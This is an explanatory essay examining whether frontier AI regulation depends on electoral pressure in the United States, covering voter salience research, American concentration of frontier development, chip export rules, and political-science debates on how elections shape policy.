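# Why AI policy may depend on public electoral pressure in the United States

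## The argument and its premises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies train such models, and the best known of these frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American or have an American owner. The US government therefore has more direct legal authority over frontier AI than other governments have, and it is accountable to American voters. Some writers and campaigners conclude that the whole world's chances of seeing frontier AI regulated depend largely on whether those voters press for regulation.

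Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. American companies carry out most frontier development.
2. The US government therefore has the most direct authority over it.
3. That government acts against industry resistance mainly when voters press it.
4. AI can become important enough to voters for them to do so.
5. The resulting policy would bear on frontier development itself.

So frontier AI policy, and much of what other countries can expect, depends on electoral pressure in the United States. Officials feel electoral pressure when they expect to gain or lose votes over an issue.

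The claim that frontier AI development is concentrated in companies under American jurisdiction is empirical. It would be false if developers in China or elsewhere did as much of this work as the American companies, or if the American companies moved it abroad. The claim that the federal government has the most direct legal authority over the developers is also empirical. It would be false if American courts kept striking down federal rules, or if another government controlled something the developers need.

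The claim about industry resistance generalises from past cases, so it is empirical too, though people can argue at length about which cases count. It would be doubtful if the government repeatedly imposed costly rules on AI companies while voters paid no attention, or if officials kept refusing to act after voters had started punishing them for inaction.

The claim that AI can become a voting issue is a prediction. It would be false if AI stayed near the bottom of voters' concerns even while it changed their jobs, or if voters blamed the changes on something else. Nobody can refute the prediction unless it has a date, which is one reason the debate focuses so much on the 2028 election. The last premise is also a prediction, about laws nobody has written yet. It would be false if angry voters got rules on electricity prices, children's chatbots and the location of data centers (here, buildings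 full of computers that train and run AI) while companies trained the next model as before.

### Who makes AI law in the United States

Congress, the federal legislature, has two chambers. All 435 members of the House of Representatives face election every two years. The 100 senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of their seats are contested at each of these elections. A bill normally becomes law when both chambers pass it and the president signs it. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Presidents also issue executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress, but a later president can cancel them. Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI, as the Brookings Institution's *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) recounts.

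State legislatures can regulate companies that do business in their states, so there has been a long fight over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. AI companies would rather face one light federal rule than many state ones. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal. According to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House returned to the idea in March 2026 with a policy framework focused on preempting state rules.

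American elections usually have two stages. Voters choose a party's candidate in a primary, and the parties' candidates face each other in the general election in November. The general election of November 3, 2026 was a midterm, which fills seats in Congress but not the presidency. Democrats won both chambers, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), but Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028, with primaries earlier that year. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI*, Herd (2026) wants people worried about AI to concentrate on those primaries.

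Much of the money in these contests goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Safety advocates also have a PAC network, Public First, but the industry has more money. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, lists AI companies among the largest donor bases of the campaign.

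### Wanting a policy and voting on it

Suppose 80% of a town's residents say the library should open on Sundays, yet nearly all of them choose their mayor on taxes and policing. The direction of opinion, meaning which policy people favour when asked, is towards Sunday opening. But the salience of library hours, meaning the weight people give the issue compared with others, especially when voting, is low, so the mayor loses few votes by keeping the library closed. Library hours could still have an issue public, a minority who care enough about the issue to switch their votes over it. A few hundred such voters could change the mayor's mind in a close race, even if everyone else stayed indifferent.

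Voters can also want action on AI even when it has little effect on how they vote. After the midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

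The premise about industry resistance depends on salience, or how much attention the public pays to an issue. Its scholarly support comes largely from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who found in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When the public pays little attention, organised business has disproportionate influence over the rules. A politician who acts on voters' vague preferences in that situation antagonises the industry without gaining votes. The book mostly studies rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, so its finding may not apply to American AI policy.

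*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a later experiment that is closer to the subject. The researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, then recontacted them and had some read press coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the coverage raised both support for regulating technology companies and the importance people attached to the issue. People for whom the issue became more important were also more willing to take political action over it, though this is only a correlation. Willingness stated in a survey does not show that people would vote on the issue, or that their votes would change the law.

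In Gultasli's interview *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper applies the theory to AI. He observes that large majorities favour some regulation of AI and that nothing meaningful has followed. He compares this to the history of American food regulation. Legislators proposed around 200 food hygiene laws between 1880 and 1900, and all failed. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal about meatpacking, and federal food regulation came after it. Culpepper adds that scandals interrupt the dominance of business only temporarily, and that they produce laws when somebody has a proposal ready. Because a book rather than an election prompted the regulation, the example supports the premise only loosely.

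### Who makes the argument

Advocates tend to defend one or two of the premises and assume the others. The best example is Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, a *Guardian* essay from March 2026. They start from an executive order of December 2025, in which Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. (The order has a similar aim to preemption, but it isn't preemption proper because an order cannot repeal a state's law.) They contrast the order with public opinion. The industry got its way even though more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a hand in AI policy, and a December poll by Navigator Research found a net 48 points in favour of more regulation.

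Their remedy is to make AI a voting issue. They predict that its political salience will grow in line with the money invested in it and its effects on society. They see this beginning in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan, where both progressives and Trump supporters have fought local data centers and swayed local officials. They think complaints that AI insults human dignity or devalues art have not won political support, and that a populist case that sets consumers against AI companies and their allies in government would do better. They invite candidates of either party to make that case. They also urge organizers to broaden the campaign beyond data centers.

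This evidence is weaker than it looks. The polls measure which way opinion leans, and the claim about how much the issue matters to voters rests on a forecast and some local disputes over energy bills and the environment. The harms the essay lists are lost jobs, a risky concentration of investment, the political power of technology companies, and damage to journalism and education. Sanders and Schneier do not discuss the training of the most capable models, or other countries, so a reader could accept everything in the essay and still doubt that frontier policy depends on American voters.

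*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for mobilising people around everyday harms from AI, on the theory that this makes the issue more salient and creates "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks. In survey data from five countries, two groups seem receptive. The data can help find supporters, but they cannot show what laws legislators would write in response to public pressure.

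Politicians have begun to use the argument too. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, reads the midterms as a vote for guardrails and says her party should not wait for 2028. Some of the companies also expect AI to be a voting issue. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, agrees with McGuire that it will be the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential race. But people who expect AI to matter to voters can still disagree about what voters will ask for. Lehane (2026), in *2028*, cites polling in which 66% of voters support continued AI development, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24% favour a pause.

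### Does it help, or is it the only way?

On a weak reading of the conclusion, electoral pressure makes frontier regulation more likely or stricter than it would otherwise be. On a strong reading, nothing else will be enough. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* comes close to the strong reading when it suggests that a broader base "may be the only way" for the field to get what it wants. The strong reading requires changing "mainly" to "only" in the premise about industry resistance, and the revised premise is much harder to show.

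The fight over the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws fits the weak reading well. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the ban, and Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits popular opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn carried to Washington. Leicht opposes building a popular movement for AI safety, so he has little reason to overstate the public's influence. He adds that politicians care less about activists' few thousand votes than about the wider public mood the activists might reveal. Senators can therefore act on the mere fear that an issue matters to voters. The executive order of December 2025 then showed that a win in Congress may settle little when a president can act alone.

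Two cases also count against the strong reading. In 2025, when hardly any voters were choosing candidates based on AI policy, California enacted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public, though it still favors more public pressure. Neither case is decisive, because SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that the governor had vetoed the year before, and a parliamentarian risks very little by making a public statement.

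### Who doubts it

Leicht's fuller objection is that salience leads to bad policy. In *Seductive Salience* he accepts that AI will become a big political issue and expects politicians to attach it to whatever they were already campaigning on. Support for a measure would then rise and fall with the economy and the national mood, and voters might blame AI for unemployment it had not caused. He thinks this is tolerable for some purposes. An angry coalition can block a bill without agreeing on anything else, and large-scale redistribution to displaced workers would never pass quietly. He argues that frontier safety is different because a slightly wrong rule can do more harm than good. For example, heavy-handed limits could lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less leverage over them. He would rather have the industry and the experts who favour regulation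 settle frontier safety through a low-profile compromise.

The problem with that bargain is that the industry may not do its part. Leicht concedes that if companies refuse every compromise, advocates have a rational motive to go to the public, and he recommends using the prospect of populism to get the companies to negotiate. That works only if the companies believe voters will eventually care about AI. His quiet route therefore also seems to depend on electoral pressure, though that pressure has not arrived yet.

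Others think voters are the wrong people to persuade. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of the think tank CeSIA, estimates that the beliefs of roughly 100 to 1,000 people will decide the matter. The author warns that the think tank's own work is persuading such people. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* recommends publicising safety incidents that make a chosen policy look urgent. A commenter on Herd's post argued that a president who feared for his own family would act regardless of what voters felt. Another replied that successful politicians have heard countless groups warn of an ultimate threat and have learned to ignore them.

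Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the midterm votes will decide what happens to AI, even though most people didn't base their vote on it. If he is right, elections can remake AI policy with hardly any public pressure over AI itself, because people who voted on prices or corruption also changed who writes the laws.

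Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column in which the technology journalist Casey Newton warned after the midterms that local bans on data centers are no substitute for regulating AI, because companies can move the centers to other states or countries. Newton also recalls that the debate over social media after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress, and that judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. An advocate of the argument could answer that few Americans ever chose a senator based on the candidate's position on Facebook, which would make social media another case of direction without salience.

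## How far frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States

Concentration means the share of frontier development done by companies under one country's jurisdiction. Nobody can measure it directly because developers keep much of their work secret. Researchers instead use proxies such as top-ranked models, chips or revenue, and their estimates vary a good deal depending on the proxy.

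Rankings of the best models make the United States look completely dominant. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model tied behind them.

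Other measures show a larger role for China. In the table below, the model counts and shares of computing power come from Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The revenue estimates come from Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, published two weeks earlier, and the scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
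|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance, May 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | no figure |
| Annualised AI revenue, 2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $11 billion (six companies) | no figure |
| Best score on Epoch's index, end of 2025 | 154 (Google DeepMind) | 145 (Alibaba) | 135 (Mistral) |

The United States accounts for a little under 70% of the notable models, but about 90% of the revenue of the eight companies. Segal puts private AI investment in the country above $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. So the concentration is in private companies, and the government's power over them is mostly legal rather than financial.

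The figure for computing power is a year and a half old and may be out of date, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also covers far more than frontier development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, a share that excludes Google.

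### How many months ahead

A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on when it is measured, because Chinese developers catch up when they release a model and fall back while they work on the next one. At the end of 2025, the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's list was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, which puts China about eight months behind. But an earlier Alibaba model had reached practically the same score in July, three months after o3.

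Europe is further behind. The best French model on the list, from Mistral, came out in May 2025, about eight months after an OpenAI model with a similar score. No Mistral model had improved on it by the end of the year, so the lag had grown to fifteen months. All these lags are rough estimates because the scores have wide margins of error. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is about 140 to 152, so the model could have been level with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best at the time.

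Mantell and Stewart report that in late 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so Chinese models trail by roughly that much in this one field.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October. On Epoch's index at the end of 2025, Alibaba's best model also scored just under 6% below Google's, which corresponds to the eight-month gap. Epoch's scale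 has no natural zero (it sets one Claude model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so a percentage of the score doesn't mean much by itself. The figures from Bloomberg Intelligence and China Daily are decent evidence that the gap is narrowing, but poor evidence that it has nearly closed.

American companies don't lead in every area. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had topped a global ranking in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps by itself.

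The premise that American companies do most frontier development is therefore true in late 2026 if "frontier" means only the very best models. If the term also includes models within about six months of the best, Chinese companies already do a substantial part of the work.

### What jurisdiction gives the US government

Congress can require a company that operates in the United States to apply for a licence, submit to tests or stop an activity. American courts can enforce the law against the company's assets and executives. Researchers who live in the country must also obey its courts, and those from abroad need visas. Large data centers are hard to hide or move, so inspectors can find those on American soil.

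Officials can also pressure a company without a new law. During a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons from late 2025 into early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

The US government's power over exports has the widest reach because it can apply to American technology in other countries. One example is a November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips.

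Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company takes delivery. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes official guidance from May 2026 that restated this rule. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia had been able to obtain high-end processors. But instead of buying chips, a Chinese developer could rent time on someone else's over the internet, from a data center in a third country.

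The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the licence requirement to chips rented out to Chinese developers. Suppose a Japanese company fills a data center with Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese developer. Whoever supplies the chips needs an American licence if they know the data center will provide the developer with a significant volume of computing power. Online shops and social media companies that use the chips to recommend products or posts are exempt.

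Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the details. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Japanese company couldn't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites, because the rule counts their combined performance. If it took on the Chinese customer a year after the chips arrived, it would need a licence at that point. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions."

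An older provision, the foreign direct product rule, applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so that law can govern a Taiwanese-made chip in a Japanese building. Foreign products with only a little American content are normally exempt, but the November rule removes this exemption for the chips it covers.

It also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system.

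All this happened without a vote in Congress. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, and the public can comment until January.

The rules reach very far, but enforcement appears weaker. Stewart reports trade data that suggest large-scale smuggling even under the older rules. In the fifteen months to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. This gap does not prove smuggling, though the prices and pattern fit known cases. Morrison Foerster also finds that the new rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, which could end up in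 court.

Officials have loosened the export controls as well as tightened them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that in January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider applications case by case. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much wider system, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights (the parameters of a trained model). The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the system, after protests from industry and allied governments, and the November rule formally repealed most of it.

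The November rule also puts no limits on how OpenAI or Anthropic train their own models, so it is not evidence that the US government will regulate US AI companies, although it is good evidence that the government can influence frontier development abroad.

### Where jurisdiction overlaps

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. It has its headquarters in London, an American parent company, and staff in both countries, and Epoch lists its models under both Britain and the United States. Parliament could regulate what happens in the London offices, and Congress could regulate Google. The effect on the count depends on which developers are leading at the time. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's list, so a strict count would have treated the frontier as partly British. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of it.

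American companies also use data centers abroad, where the host government can tax them, inspect them or cut off their electricity. The US government keeps its authority over the parent company and, through export law, over many of the chips. Two governments can regulate the same data center, and the company may have to follow the stricter rules.

Chinese open-weight models are harder for the US government to control. It can limit a Chinese company's supply of chips, but it can't tell that company what to test before release, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to offer such models, but that would do little about copies running elsewhere.

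American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, so Taiwan and the Netherlands also have some leverage. Stewart cites an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to frontier regulation in the United States is that it would let China overtake the country. This is a serious problem for the argument about American voters. If that happened, the regulation they had pushed for would have moved the frontier to a country where they have no say and the rules don't apply.

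Segal thinks the United States will probably keep its lead in AI if the government maintains good relations with the companies and a regulatory environment that supports innovation. If the government oversteps or politicises the relationship, he expects innovation to slow and foreign partners to stop trusting American technology.

The narrowing gap supports the objection, and so does its size. If the lead is six months, a rule that made American companies wait three months before training a new model would use up half of it, assuming that Chinese companies didn't wait too. If the same wait applied to the next model, the lead could be gone. Export controls haven't prevented the narrowing. They have been in place since October 2022, and Chinese companies have answered, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, with leaner and more efficient methods. (The gap might have narrowed faster without the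 controls, of course.)

But the size of the effect depends on the rule. Complying with a law that requires a company to publish its safety procedures and report accidents takes lawyers and some staff time, which seems unlikely to delay research by months. American companies can afford a compliance department, since they have about ten times the revenue of their Chinese competitors, and the United States has five times China's computing power. The objection is much stronger against a long compulsory pause than against the kinds of rules legislators have actually passed.

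Washington can also slow its competitor while regulating at home, which is roughly the aim of the November rule. Someone mainly worried about the American lead could also support other ways to protect it, such as more money for catching chip smugglers or easier visas for researchers. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. An immigration policy that kept them away might help China more than a reporting requirement would.

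Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI can't settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about values. Some advocates of regulation would give up a little American influence to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Their opponents answer that a catastrophe could just as well come from a Chinese developer that American law doesn't bind. This argument is stronger when the gap is smaller, and weaker if the United States and China can agree on limits for both countries.

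### Would the companies leave?

The companies might move abroad instead. There is good evidence that AI developers will at least move their computing to where the rules allow it. Chinese developers who couldn't import American chips rented them in other countries, and the US government took three years after its 2023 rule to close that route. American companies could likewise train models in foreign data centers if domestic rules became too expensive. Casey Newton has similarly warned that local bans on data centers would only push them elsewhere.

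A company that moved its training abroad would still be subject to American law as long as its headquarters stayed in the United States. Under the November rule, an American company can take advanced chips to Singapore without a licence, but it would need one if it moved its headquarters there and became a Singaporean company. Even then, Congress could forbid it to serve American customers until it met American standards.

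OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in California since its frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. This shows that companies don't leave at the first sign of regulation, but it is only weak evidence that they would stay under stricter rules, because the law requires little. A slow shift seems more likely than a sudden departure. Companies could build new data centers abroad, or American cloud companies could offer more Chinese models because training their own had become a burden.

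### Whether the concentration will last

If frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, the American lead in chips protects the concentration of frontier development in the United States. Figures that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 make this less certain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a chart of how OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the equivalent chart for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

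He wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform that many operations in three months. A country with 15% of the world's AI computing power could do this.

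Many proposals for international agreements assume that governments can watch every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. The next day, the forum user backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that if the necessary size keeps shrinking, there will soon be too many clusters to watch. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. He guessed that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 would need about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods.

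Computing power also helps people find better algorithms. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which researchers (human or AI) come up with ideas and chips run the experiments that test them. In one version, the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If two countries had equal research labour but one had five times the research computing power, that country's software would improve about twice as fast (5 to the power 0.45 is 2.06). The actual ratio of research computing power is unknown, and good ideas spread across borders. Still, on this model the American lead in chips keeps producing a lead in algorithms even when each training run is small.

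Segal also raises the possibility that, if AI systems can speed up AI development itself, the leading countries could pull away and middle powers such as the European Union, India or Japan might never catch up. The concentration in the United States and China would then become harder to reverse. Whether the United States would also pull away from China depends on which country developed such systems first, and a six-month lead might then be worth much more than it is now.

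More efficient training is already a problem for SB 53, which uses training compute to decide which models it covers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported the bill. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has been proposing 10²⁵ instead since June, and that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies because it trains more efficiently.

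The November chip rule has the same weakness. A Chinese developer that rented just under the permitted limit, again at 40% of maximum speed, would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, but about one year to carry out 10²⁵. If algorithms improve enough for 10²⁵ operations to produce a frontier model, the Bureau will have to lower its limit too.

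## How elections can change policy

The US government has the legal means to regulate frontier developers, so the question is what would make it use them. Votes can change policy in several ways, some of which require much less public interest in AI than others.

### Replacing officials or scaring them

Voters can replace an official with someone who wants a different policy, even if they vote for other reasons, as Hashim thinks most did in the midterms.

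Replacing a politician changes AI policy only if the candidates disagree about it, and the median voter theorem gives a reason to expect that they often won't. If voters can be ordered from those who want no AI rules to those who want the strictest, and two candidates care only about winning, each candidate moves towards the voter in the middle, because whoever is closer to that voter gets more than half the votes. Both candidates end up with the same policy, so it makes no difference which of them wins. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) points out that this prediction follows only when politics has a single dimension. Voters choose between candidates who also have positions on taxes, abortion, immigration and many other issues, so a candidate can be far from the median voter on AI and still win.

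The theorem's second mechanism is that officials change position because they fear losing. Gun control in the Senate is an example. One study in *A pen and a phone*, National Affairs' roundup of political research, found that some senators switch to the pro-gun side as re-election approaches. Only Democrats did this, and only in states with a medium-sized group of pro-gun voters. Presumably a tiny group can't threaten a senator, and a senator whose state has a very large group already votes its way throughout the term.

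In the same roundup, Jason DeBacker analyzed a long record of Senate votes and found that senators who change position do worse at the next election. Most politicians have said little about frontier AI so far, so they can probably still change their minds with little electoral risk. That will become harder once they have taken sides.

In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) tested whether public opinion affects policy both by changing who holds office and by leading officials to anticipate future elections. They treated opinion as one overall preference for more liberal or more conservative policy, and built several indicators of what the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court did. Policy followed opinion in all four institutions, although the strength of the response and the mechanism behind it varied. This is evidence that electoral pressure can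 affect the general direction of government, but a public that moved left could still get a more generous health policy and no AI policy.

Researchers disagree about whether elections change policy more by replacing officials or by making sitting officials fear defeat. Matsusaka (2024) finds that legislators vote primarily according to their own ideology and only secondarily according to their constituents' opinions. If fear were the main mechanism, close elections and media attention should bring legislators closer to their voters, but in his data they do not reliably do so. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2017), which studied the American states from 1936 to 2014, found that changes in party control explained only part of the response to opinion, so sitting officials must have adapted too. Both findings could be right if officials follow large, slow shifts in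 opinion but not their constituents' views on a particular bill. If so, a campaign for one AI law should focus more on who gets elected than on making current officials fear losing their seats.

A more sceptical book, *Politicians Don't Pander*, argues that politicians don't habitually follow public opinion on major decisions, and finds that they have become less responsive to it over time. It cites the impeachment of Bill Clinton, when Republicans openly discussed their decision to disregard the public's view.

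### Fear of opinions that voters don't hold yet

Polls may understate electoral pressure because politicians also worry about what voters might think later. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that before a vote, legislators consider whether people who are paying no attention now could become angry by the next election, perhaps because a challenger tells them what happened. The risk to legislators is greatest when voters can notice a harm, connect it to a government action, and see that their own representative supported that action.

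This logic fits the Senate's 2025 rejection of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A challenger could easily have run an advertisement against a senator who voted to stop states from protecting children from chatbots. It is much harder to punish a senator for Congress's failure to vote on testing frontier models, because there is no record of who would have opposed it and the harm may not have happened yet. Fear of future public opinion should therefore do more to stop unpopular AI bills than to pass new rules, unless supporters can force a recorded vote.

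Gilens and Page discuss an older version of the idea from the political scientist V. O. Key, who called such opinion "latent". They say they cannot test it because nobody has good data on people's underlying interests and values. They suspect that latent opinion rarely differs much from what people tell pollsters, except in special circumstances such as recessions and disastrous wars. Sudden job losses or a serious AI accident could plausibly be such circumstances.

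### Parties, primaries and ballot measures

A whole party can take a position on an issue. Its leaders in Congress can then decide which bills get a vote, and voters can guess a candidate's position from the party label. This happened with abortion. In the early 1970s, both parties had members on each side, so a voter who cared about the issue had to look up the individual candidate. By the 1990s, voters could usually tell a candidate's position from the party label.

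If one party adopts a position on AI, the other may start opposing it. That would make legislation harder to pass, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which is more than either party usually has. In his post on the 2028 primaries, Herd cites a poll in which partisan differences over AI were negligible, and he suggests aiming arguments at conservatives to keep the issue balanced between the parties.

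Primaries let voters choose among candidates before party affiliation largely decides the general election. In a district that always elects Republicans, the Republican primary effectively chooses the representative. Candidates in the same primary also agree on most issues, so a disagreement over AI competes with fewer other disagreements than it would in the general election.

In about half the states, citizens can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law on the ballot. Sometimes the prospect of a vote is enough to make legislators act. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart gathered the signatures for a privacy measure in California that large technology companies opposed. The legislature hurriedly passed a privacy law, and he withdrew the measure. But companies can use the same procedure. Two years later Uber, Lyft and other app companies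 spent around $200 million supporting a California measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees, and voters approved it.

The United States has no national ballot measures, and Congress could preempt a state ballot measure on frontier AI. Caughey and Warshaw also found no clear sign that direct democracy makes state policy more responsive to public opinion.

### Do ordinary voters have any influence?

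If Gilens and Page are right, voters may be unable to change policy through elections when richer people or organised interests disagree with them. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among Americans with median incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took.

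Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, taken alone, predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added economic elites and interest groups to the model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, while elites had a coefficient of 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get what they want only when elites or organised interests want it too.

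The main problem is that the two income groups want nearly the same things. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error, which makes it hard to separate the groups' influences in a statistical model. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, created artificial data with the same correlations and gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4. The method still estimated that coefficient as practically zero in more than 20% of trials. This stopped happening when he reduced the correlation.

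Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) avoided the problem in *When do the Rich Win?* by counting how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, policy changes that only the rich favoured were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle class favoured.

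Gilens also looked only at policies on which support differed between income groups by more than ten percentage points, and poor and middle-income Americans again seemed to have no influence. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within separate groups disappears in the combined data.

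An invented example shows how. Suppose the policies that the rich like more than the poor do have a better chance of adoption in general:

| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the rich like the policy more | Adopted, if the poor like it more | Adopted, all policies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | no such policies | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | no such policies | 35% | 35% |

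Within each kind, policies with more support among the poor are adopted more often. But the adoption rate is flat in the combined column, so the poor appear to have no influence. (The example assumes equal numbers of each kind at 50%.) When Enns simulated data in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence, Gilens's method gave the rich a coefficient of 0.49 and the poor −0.01.

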